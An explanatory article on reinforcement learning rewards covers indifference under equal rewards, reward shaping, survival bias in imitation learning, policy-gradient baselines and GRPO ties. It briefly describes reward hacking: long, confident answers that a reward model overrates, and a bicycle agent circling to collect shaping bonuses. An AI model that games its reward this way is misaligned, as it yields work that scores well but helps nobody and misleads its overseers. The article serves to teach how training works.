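# When equal rewards leave a learning agent indifferent, and how to limit reward weights

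## How rewards give a learning agent preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical scores, without being shown the right move. The program tries things, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more common. Programs that learned video games from scratch made the method well known, and it is now a standard part of training chatbots.

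Rewards are numbers, and they lead a learning agent to favour one outcome over another only when the outcomes' rewards differ. If two outcomes earn the same reward, the agent's habits, chance and the details of the training method determine which one it produces. If one outcome earns far more than the rest, the agent may become much less reliable in exchange for a small chance of reaching it. Because rewards only approximate what the designer wants, a strong push towards high rewards can also produce behaviour that scores well but helps nobody.

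### Agents, returns and policies

The agent is the learning program. At each step it is in some situation, called a state, and takes an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. An episode is one complete run from start to finish. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

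*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, illustrates the set-up with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off more or less at random. After many episodes it settles on a sensible rule, such as turning the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

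A single reward says little about a policy, because an action can pay off much later. What counts is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount on the later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 received ten steps from now adds about 0.70 to the return, less than an immediate reward of 1. Discounting can therefore make two returns equal or unequal. Two episodes with the same rewards in a different order have equal returns when γ = 1, but usually unequal returns when γ is less than 1.

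The environment and the policy both involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. Its expected return is the average over all those runs, and policies are ranked by this average. Saying that an agent "prefers" policy A to policy B means only that A has the higher expected return, whether or not the program wants anything.

### A task with three outcomes

Suppose the agent writes a short piece of software and hands it in once. The episode has one step, so the return is the reward. Software that fails earns 0, passable software earns 1, and excellent software earns a larger reward H.

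Take two policies. A cautious one uses a plain design that comes out passable 90% of the time and fails 10% of the time. An ambitious one uses a clever design that comes out excellent 40% of the time and fails otherwise. Their expected rewards are

$$\text{cautious: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9, \qquad \text{ambitious: } 0.4 \times H + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4H.$$

With H = 2, the ambitious policy is worth 0.8 and ranks below the cautious one. With H = 2.25, the two tie. With H = 3, the ambitious policy is worth 1.2 and ranks above the cautious one, although it still fails more often than it succeeds. Changing H doesn't change the quality of the software, so the designer's choice of H also determines how much risk of failure an excellent result can justify.

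### How training passes the differences on

A ranking of policies changes nothing by itself. Something has to move the agent's policy towards the better ones, and for language models that is mostly the policy gradient, a family of training methods. The procedure is short. Run the current policy, look at the actions it happened to take, make the ones that scored well a little more probable and the ones that scored badly a little less, then repeat with the new policy. For a one-step task the basic update is

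$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \,(R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and α for the size of the training step. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action *a* more probable in state *s*. R is the reward the action earned, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of recent attempts. The difference R − b is the advantage. Lambert explains that a positive advantage makes the sampled action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero advantage leaves the policy unchanged.

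The software task shows what the update does on average. Let q be the probability that the agent picks the ambitious design, and let one parameter control q through the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The direction factor is then 1 − q after an ambitious attempt and −q after a cautious one. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives

$$\text{average update} \;\propto\; q(1-q)\,(0.4H - 0.9).$$

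The baseline drops out, and this is true beyond the example. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1, so a push of equal strength on every action cancels out. A baseline does affect the noise, however. Without one, every passable program would be pushed upwards merely because 1 is greater than 0, and training would depend on these pushes cancelling out over a limited number of samples.

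The average update is proportional to q(1 − q) as well as to the reward gap, so the agent learns a preference slowly when it rarely tries the preferred behaviour. With H = 3, the ambitious design is worth 0.3 more than the cautious one, however often the agent currently chooses it. If the agent tries the ambitious design half the time, the average update is 0.075 times the step size. If it tries it once in a hundred attempts, the average update is about 0.003 times the step size, some 25 times smaller.

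### Rewards for language models

A language model fits this scheme with a few simplifications. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. One prompt and one answer make a complete episode, with a single reward and normally no discounting. The model has already learned to write from a large amount of text, so it does not start from random behaviour.

The reward comes from one of two places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person picks answer *i* over answer *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

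$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that about 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer.

The alternative is an automatic checker, for tasks where a program can test the answer. Lambert's example is a question asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A script extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs a set of tests. A checker of this kind has two reward levels, so all correct answers get the same reward, even if some are clumsy.

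*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which the designer wants to maximise but cannot compute, from the proxy reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when the agent raises the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward. A familiar example is long, confident answers that a reward model scores highly even though they are no more useful.

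A common safeguard is the KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \sum_{y} \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where y runs over possible answers, π_ref is a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The sum is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. It grows fastest when the new model puts a lot of probability on answers that the reference model would hardly ever write.

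Suppose the reference policy picks the ambitious design half the time and H = 3. Moving to 90% ambitious raises the expected reward from 1.05 to 1.17, a gain of 0.12. The divergence, measured on the choice of design alone, is about 0.37. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.037, which is less than the gain, but at β = 0.5 it is 0.18, which is more. A difference in reward must therefore be large enough to outweigh the penalty before it changes behaviour much. Lambert reports that most training from human feedback still uses a penalty, while many developers who train models on checkable reasoning problems have switched it off.

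### Three meanings of "indifferent"

People use the word "indifferent" for three separate facts about an agent.

Strictly, an agent is indifferent between two options when they have equal expected return. At H = 2.25, the cautious and ambitious designs both have an expected return of 0.9, so the reward favors neither. This depends only on the reward and the task, so it holds whatever the agent currently does.

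Indifference can also mean that training produces no update, which depends on the training method and the attempts sampled. Or it can mean that the agent's current policy chooses at random, picking each option about half the time.

When two designs have equal expected returns, the agent's policy can still change, and the agent need not choose each design half the time. At the tie, where H = 2.25, with a baseline of 0.9, an ambitious attempt has an advantage of +1.35 if it succeeds and −0.9 if it fails. Weighted by their chances of 40% and 60%, these advantages cancel, but each attempt still moves the policy, so over a finite run the agent can drift towards one design by luck. An agent that always chooses the ambitious design earns the same on average as one that never does. Adding a KL penalty breaks this tie in favour of the reference model's existing mix of designs.

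An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by not changing its behavior even though the returns differ. Suppose H = 3, so the ambitious design is worth more, but the agent chooses it so rarely that it never appears among the sampled attempts. If every sampled attempt is cautious and passable, every reward is 1, the average is 1, and every advantage is zero. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against the other answers to the same prompt, has this problem whenever a whole group earns the same reward. Random choice may only mean that training has barely begun. The untrained thermostat flips its heater arbitrarily even though a warm room earns more than a cold one.

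Confusing indifference with randomness is understandable, because the link between them is more plausible for human choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), which studies how to learn rewards from people's choices, notes that a person who is almost indifferent between two courses of events may choose differently on different occasions, but it still keeps preferences separate from choice probabilities. The distinction matters more for a trained agent, because a 50–50 policy could come from indifference, too little training, or a reference model that was already 50–50.

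### What rewards can express

All this assumes that rewards can represent the preferences a designer has in mind. The reward hypothesis, associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If it is true, a designer who knows which outcomes are better than others can always find rewards that match those preferences.

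Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what the claim requires. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles over histories, and they prove that a reward can represent the ranking if and only if it satisfies five conditions. The reward here is a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step. Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

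- Completeness: of any two options, one ranks higher or they tie.
- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same chance of some third thing leaves their order alone.
- Continuity: for any middling option there is a break-even gamble between a better and a worse one, as there was between the two software designs.

Under the fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the gap between them by that step's discount factor.

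These conditions rule out some preferences. Completeness allows a tie but excludes having no view. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally happy with an apple or a banana from being unable to compare justice with mercy, but a reward function assigns numbers in both cases. Bowling and colleagues also show that the goal of maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another above a floor can violate both independence and continuity. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem in the same form, with the four classical conditions plus the one about time.

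Two years before that theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and the task is to take different actions in the two states. Two policies do this. For both to be optimal, both actions must be equally good in each state, but then the two policies that take the same action in both states are also optimal, because any combination of equally good actions is equally good. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their condition about time, and note that a richer definition of the state removes the problem.

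Exact ties are harder to arrange than near ties. In the same two-state world, suppose that three of the four policies are acceptable and only "second action in both states" is bad. Any reward that makes the three good policies exactly equal makes the bad one equal too. A slightly lower reward for the second action in each state ranks the bad policy below the other three, but it also creates small differences among the good ones. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments and checked which sets some reward could single out. In nearly every setting, no reward could single out some of the sets. Clearly more sets could be singled out when the good policies only had to be close in value than when they had to be equal.

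## Which reward functions produce the same preferences

A reward function assigns a reward to each step, usually based on the state, the action and the next state. Two reward functions can look different and still rank all policies in the same order. An agent that maximises expected return then has the same preferences under both. In the extreme case, a reward function ranks all policies equally.

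### Constant rewards

Suppose every step earns the same reward c, whatever the agent does. If each episode lasts exactly T steps and γ is less than 1, the return is

$$c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, the return is cT, and with discounting in an episode that never ends, it is c/(1 − γ). None of these expressions depends on the agent's actions, so every policy has the same expected return and is optimal. This holds whether c is 100 or −100. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward function trivial when it gives all policies the same value.

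The same arithmetic covers a constant added to some other reward. Replace each reward r by ar + b, with a positive. The return G becomes

$$G' = aG + b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, and a positive factor a scales the gaps between policies without changing their signs. The ranking therefore stays the same, including for gambles. In the software task, the cautious and ambitious designs tie when failure, passable work and excellent work earn 0, 1 and 2.25. Multiplying those rewards by 10 and adding 5 gives 5, 15 and 27.5, and the designs still tie, at 14 each. A factor of zero would erase every preference, and a negative factor would reverse them.

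Rescaling the reward can still change the result of training. With a KL penalty of fixed coefficient β, multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so the agent moves further from its reference model. Adding a constant to the reward does not have this effect.

### Two reward levels

If a reward function has only two values, even the gap between them is irrelevant to the ranking. Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, proves this in his course notes. Let a step earn r if something good happens and s otherwise, with r > s. Let N be the discounted number of steps in an episode, which is 1/(1 − γ) if it never ends. After action *a*, let g_a be the expected discounted number of good steps. The other steps earn s, so the expected return is

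$$g_a r + (N - g_a)s = Ns + g_a(r-s),$$

and the difference between actions *a* and *b* is (g_a − g_b)(r − s). Since r − s is positive, the better action is the one with more good steps, however large or small the gap in reward.

Suppose γ = 0.9, so that there are N = 10 discounted steps in total, and action *a* leads to 6 discounted good steps and action *b* to 5. With rewards of 10 and 9, the two actions are worth 96 and 95. With rewards of 10 and 0, they are worth 60 and 50, and the optimal policy is the same. A checker that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one could therefore award 10 and 9 without changing which policy is best, though the smaller gap would weigh less against a KL penalty. With three reward levels, the values can't be chosen this freely, because no rescaling can move the middle reward relative to the other two, and its position affects how much risk the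 agent will take.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Some tasks give a reward only at the end, so a learning agent gets little feedback along the way. Designers often add bonuses for progress, which is called reward shaping, but the agent may then collect the bonuses instead of finishing the task. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a well-known case from Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards a goal but did not punish it for heading away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

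Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states leading to a goal worth 100, where every move has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each move to the right, a step right gives 2 and a step left still gives −1. Going right and back gives a total of +1, so an agent that repeats this long enough collects more than the goal is worth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids the trap. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and on each move from s to s′ add

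$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In Klassen's row the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. The bonus adds 3 to the reward for each move right and subtracts 3 for each move left, so a trip right and back still has a total reward of −2.

The proof adds up the bonuses along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

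Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel and only the first and last terms remain. In an episode that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero with γⁿ, provided that γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect because it doesn't choose where it starts. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same, including those between bad policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the converse, that a change to the reward shifts every return from a given starting state by the same constant only if it is potential-based shaping.

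When an episode ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that this term can change the optimal policy. Suppose an undiscounted task has two exits. The left one earns 1 and has potential 0, the right one earns 0 and has potential 5, and the starting state has potential 0. After shaping, the left exit is worth 1 and the right exit is worth 5, so the agent now prefers the right exit even though it earns less. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode can end.

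The best possible potential is the highest expected return obtainable from each state. Klassen notes that this makes learning easy, because the best action in every state is then worth 0 and every other action is worth less. Designers don't know these returns in advance, so they guess. In a grid world where an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. A bad guess can slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best.

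Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus F changes the optimal behaviour for some environment and some original reward. A designer who knows the environment can still use other bonuses if they are small enough. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, in a known environment, a bonus preserves the ranking of policies under every possible original reward exactly when all policies would be optimal if the bonus were the only reward. If the bonus gives every policy the same total, adding it to the original reward leaves the ranking unchanged. Conversely, if the original reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie, so a bonus that preserves the ranking must leave them tied.

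A bonus is harmless if it would leave the agent indifferent as the only reward. A constant bonus meets this condition when episodes never end, and a lemma in *Relative Value Learning* (2026) treats it as a special case of shaping. If every state has the same potential −k, the shaping formula gives a bonus of (1 − γ)k at every step.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, but many current systems revise their bonuses during training. If the potential changes over time, the sum still telescopes as long as the amount subtracted on leaving a state equals the amount credited on arriving there, so recomputing the bonus in between breaks the cancellation.

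### A catalogue of harmless changes

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out systematically what each kind of change to a reward function leaves unaltered. Besides shaping and positive scaling, they consider moving reward between possible next states, which they call S′-redistribution. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 in one and 0 in the other have the same expected value as a reward of 1 in both.

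Earlier work left open when two reward functions rank all policies alike. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that they do so if and only if they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, and credits the proof to Skalse and Abate.

| What has to stay the same | Changes to the reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Expected return of each action under a given policy | Redistribution between next states |
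| Behaviour of an agent that favours better actions with a fixed degree of randomness | Redistribution; shaping |
| Ranking of gambles over whole episodes | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; positive scaling; any change to steps that cannot occur |
| Ranking of all policies | Redistribution; shaping; positive scaling |
| Set of optimal policies | All of these, and any other change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |

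The second row omits scaling because scaling up the reward widens the gaps between actions, which makes an agent with a fixed degree of randomness choose the best action more often. Scaling interacts with a KL penalty for the same reason. The last row allows many more changes than the one above it, because a change to the reward can reorder all the inferior policies and leave the best one the same. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole order may be prudent, since practical training often stops short of the optimum.

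These equivalences hold for one environment at a time. If the coin in the example starts to favour the 2-point state 90% of the time, the first reward is worth 1.8 on average and the second is still worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the next state change, the expected values of two previously equivalent rewards can differ by any amount. Shaping still preserves preferences after such a change, because the telescoping sum doesn't depend on those probabilities.

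### When episodes can end early

The argument that constant rewards leave the agent indifferent holds only if every policy faces the same number of steps. If the agent can end the episode, only a constant reward of zero leaves it indifferent to episode length. With a reward of +1 per step and γ = 0.9, a 2-step episode returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and a 10-step episode returns 6.51, so the agent prefers to keep going. With −1 per step, the returns are −1.9 and −6.51, and it prefers to stop.

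The constant favours long episodes only because it stops when the episode ends, which is equivalent to the agent receiving zero reward at every later step. If the agent kept receiving +1 per step after the end, the 2-step episode would be worth 1.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10, and the 10-step episode would also be worth 10.

Humphrys's result also fails here. Suppose one policy achieves the good event at the first step, which ends the episode, and another runs for ten steps without achieving it. If the good event earns 10 and every other step earns 0, the policies return 10 and 0. If every other step earns 9 instead, they return 10 and 58.6 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent now prefers the policy that never succeeds. A language model that gets one reward for a whole answer avoids this problem because its episode has one step, however long the answer is.

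*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two test environments built around this effect. Each has three states and lasts at most ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between two states or enter the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the agent should keep moving back and forth. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so it should end the episode as soon as it can.

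They used these environments to check methods that learn from people, including generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the agent's steps from an expert's, and rewards the agent for steps the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third did the reverse. The algorithm was nominally the same in all three, so GAIL's score on a task with variable length may depend on whether the implementation's built-in bias suits the task.

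Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns rewards from comparisons between pieces of behaviour, and its performance ranged from expert to random. The implementation compares pieces of equal length, which all tie when every step earns the same reward. The comparisons therefore contain no information about whether a step is worth +1 or −1, and the agent kept the random reward it started with.

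### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) traced the bias in GAIL to its reward formula. Let D be the discriminator's estimated probability that a step came from the expert. A common choice of reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so additional steps can only add reward. This causes survival bias, where the agent stays in the episode even when the expert would finish. The alternative, log D, is never positive and causes termination bias, where the agent ends the episode early. Both biases arise because the implementations give a reward of zero to the state after an episode ends.

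In one three-state example, the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent could instead step back from the second state to the first and repeat the first move before going to the goal. At γ = 0.99, this detour gives a lower return only if the first move's reward is less than about 2% of the final move's. With a fully trained discriminator, the first move's reward would be about 63% of the final move's, so the agent prefers the detour.

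The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, which gives the same positive reward for every step, and used it to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper's episode ends when it gets into a bad pose, so most of the task is staying upright. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. On two tasks where a robot arm has to reach or push a block quickly, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations and a trained discriminator.

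They fix this by adding an explicit state for "the episode is over" instead of assuming that the end is worth zero. The discriminator learns a reward for that state, and the reward is counted as continuing after the end. The same accounting brought the 2-step and 10-step episodes back to 10 each.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) show in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that survival bias can arise even with an ideal discriminator, which rewards expert actions and gives zero for anything else. Looping forever earns more reward than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is at least 0.618, and practical discount factors are close to 1. They also trained agents in five grid worlds. Empty and DoorKey end only when the agent reaches the goal, which DoorKey hides behind a locked door. The other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor ends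 when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends if the agent opens the blue door before the red one, and DistShift ends if it touches lava.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant positive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant negative | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
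| Learned reward for the end state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The numbers are success rates over 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. Agents trained with the constant positive reward never finished a task. Agents trained with the constant negative reward solved Empty without learning anything from the expert, since reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. Learning a reward for the end state worked poorly in GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the single shared end state, which makes opening the wrong door look much like opening the right one.

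Their own proposal, in the last row, is a reward that can be positive or negative. An agent that loops has to take steps the expert would not take, and this reward penalises those steps, as well as a wrong final step. The margin over log D is small, given only three training runs, so the evidence for the proposal is modest. The proposal also conflicts with an earlier finding by Kostrikov and colleagues that a reward of this form still caused early stopping, because the discriminator easily recognises the agent early in training and most rewards are then negative. They saw the problem in tasks where the agent has to stay alive, while all five grid worlds reward finishing. A mixed-sign reward therefore looks like a good fix for tasks with a goal, but has less support where survival matters.

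### Ties that force other ties

A designer may want the agent to be indifferent between some policies while still preferring others, but the structure of the environment limits which combinations are possible. In Abel and colleagues' two-state world, any reward function that gives three of the four policies equal value also gives the fourth that value. Skalse and colleagues use a similar example in which a simple calculation shows why.

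There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, 0 and 1. Action 0 always leads to state 0, and action 1 always leads to state 1. Episodes start in either state with equal probability and never end, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. J₀₁ is the expected return of the policy that takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and the other policies are labeled the same way.

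Consider the policy that always takes action 0. Half its episodes start in state 0 and collect R(0,0) for ever, which is worth 2R(0,0). The other half collect R(1,0) once and then R(0,0) for ever, which is worth R(1,0) + R(0,0). Averaging the two halves, and doing the same for the other policies, gives

$$\begin{aligned}
J_{00} &= 1.5\,R(0,0) + 0.5\,R(1,0), & J_{11} &= 1.5\,R(1,1) + 0.5\,R(0,1),\\
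J_{01} &= R(0,0) + R(1,1), & J_{10} &= R(0,1) + R(1,0).
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the top two and comparing them with the bottom two,

$$J_{00} + J_{11} = 1.5\,J_{01} + 0.5\,J_{10}.$$

This equation holds for every reward function, so if any three of the returns equal v, the fourth must too, and the reward is trivial. Just two policies can tie. For example, setting R(0,0) = 0, R(0,1) = 3, R(1,0) = 2 and R(1,1) = 1 makes J₀₀ and J₀₁ both 1, with J₁₁ = 3 and J₁₀ = 5.

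The equation restricts strict preferences too. The average of J₀₀ and J₁₁ lies between J₀₁ and J₁₀, so the two policies that always take the same action can't both rank above or both rank below the other two. That rules out 8 of the 24 possible orders, and the unequal weights rule out 4 more. Skalse and colleagues found by computer that exactly 12 orders are achievable.

Their other example needs no discounting. A household robot chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns a separate, fixed reward for each. Suppose its owner doesn't care about the attic as long as the bedroom and kitchen are clean. Cleaning all three rooms ties with cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen if the attic's reward is zero, but then the robot is also indifferent between cleaning only the attic and cleaning nothing. The owner can avoid this by scoring each of the eight combinations of rooms separately. Similarly,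 a reward model or checker that scores a language model's whole answer can give two answers the same reward without affecting the reward for any other answer.

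## What training does when every sampled answer earns the same reward

Training a language model with a right-or-wrong checker produces many ties. If every answer the model could write earned the same reward, the average update would be zero. But training uses only a handful of sampled answers, so the actual update depends on the baseline. With a badly chosen baseline, the model can drift towards one of several equally good answers. With GRPO's baseline, it learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled answers tie.

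### Equal rewards cancel only on average

Suppose that every answer *a* to a prompt *s* earns the same reward c, and that the baseline b does not depend on the answer. The average update direction is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,(c-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = (c-b)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = (c-b)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = (c-b)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

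The gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so in the first step the probability multiplying each term cancels the one in the denominator. This leaves the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1. The result holds for every c, every b and every policy. It also holds for random rewards if every answer has the same average reward. In a task with several steps, the same proof applies if every episode has the same return.

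A single update need not be zero. Take two actions, give each a score, and make each action's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. Both actions earn a reward of 1, there is no baseline, and the step size is 1. If the agent happens to sample the first action, the update adds 0.5 to its score and subtracts 0.5 from the other, and its probability becomes

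$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.73.$$

If the agent had sampled the second action instead, the first action's probability would have fallen to 0.27, and the two possible changes in score cancel on average. But the agent makes only one of them, and it draws its next sample from the new policy, which picks the first action 73% of the time. Picking the first action again raises its probability to 0.82, while picking the second lowers it to 0.39. The upward steps are smaller but more frequent, so the average change in score is still zero. Even so, the agent can spend long stretches mostly picking one action that is no better than the other.

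The size and sign of the constant reward affect the updates, although they don't affect how policies rank. If both actions earn 10, one update raises the sampled action's probability from 0.50 to 0.99995. If both earn −1, that probability falls to 0.27 and the agent tends to switch to the other action. A baseline equal to the constant makes every advantage zero, so none of these updates happen.

### Committing too early

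*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls an agent's behaviour committal when the agent raises the probability of whatever it has just done, good or bad. This happens when the baseline is low, because most rewards then lie above it. With a high baseline, most sampled actions become less likely, so the agent keeps trying others.

They proved that the commitment can be permanent under natural policy gradient, a variant that in this setting divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. Their task has two actions, and the better one earns 1 while the worse one earns 0. With a baseline of −1, even the worse action has a positive advantage. Each time the agent picks it, the gap between the scores widens by a roughly constant amount, so the chance of trying the better action shrinks exponentially with the number of picks in a row. The sum of those chances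 is so small that the agent may never try the better action again. In 100 runs of 200 updates, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse action at three increasing step sizes.

Ordinary policy gradient is less prone to this, because its updates shrink as the probability of the sampled action approaches 1. After the agent picks the same action k times in a row, the chance of trying the other action falls only about as fast as 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent eventually tries the other action again, though it may take a very long time.

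Chung and colleagues tested whether baselines matter only because they reduce noise. They compared two baselines that produce equally noisy updates, one 0.5 above the least noisy baseline and one 0.5 below it, on a task with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some runs with the lower one settled on the action worth 0.7. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports this result with a proof that natural policy gradient can settle permanently on an inferior action without a baseline, but converges to the best action if the baseline is the average reward under the current policy and the step size is suitable. The noise has no upper limit in either case, so the benefit must come from less aggressive updates.

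When all rewards equal c, the average reward is also c, so using it as the baseline removes the drift entirely. Drift remains if only some answers tie. Suppose answers A and B earn 1 and answer C earns 0. The average lies between 0 and 1, so A and B both have positive advantages, and whichever the model samples more often gains more. The drift fades only as the model stops producing C. By then the model may write A almost every time, and the reward does not push it back toward B.

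This can be a loss where variety is useful, as in creative writing or scientific search. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single reward function with several, each favouring a different good answer. A set of sampled answers is then scored under each function by the highest reward any answer in the set earns. If the functions are equally likely and each rewards exactly one answer, the only optimal policy gives all those answers equal probability. The designer has to supply these functions, which requires more information than a checker provides.

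### When a whole GRPO group ties

GRPO samples G answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the spread of the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d + \epsilon},$$

where m is the group's average reward, d is the standard deviation of its rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 6 of 8 answers are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. (Dividing by the spread can also make unequal rewards look alike.)

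If all eight answers are correct, every numerator is 1 − 1 = 0. If all eight are wrong, every numerator is 0 − 0 = 0. Either way, the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. This is called advantage collapse. It prevents the drift in the two-action example, but it also means the checker's grades for those eight answers have no effect on the model.

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* that when every answer in a group earns the same reward, only the KL penalty still affects the update, so it pulls the model back towards its reference model. They trained agents that operate phone apps, where many actions earn either full reward or none. The share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 0.14 at the start of training to 0.48 later on. As the agent became more consistent, the rewards influenced it less and the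 penalty had relatively more influence.

This happens only when the total rewards are equal. Many training set-ups add small rewards for length or format to the main reward for correctness. When all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, these side rewards alone determine the update. *EFRame* (2025) warns that training may then favour wrong answers for being short, or penalise correct ones for being long, and its experiments use plain right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

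### How often groups tie

Let p be the chance that the model answers a given prompt correctly. If the G answers are independent, the chance of a tie is the chance that all are correct plus the chance that all are wrong:

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Chance of a correct answer | Ties with 4 answers | Ties with 8 answers | Ties with 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
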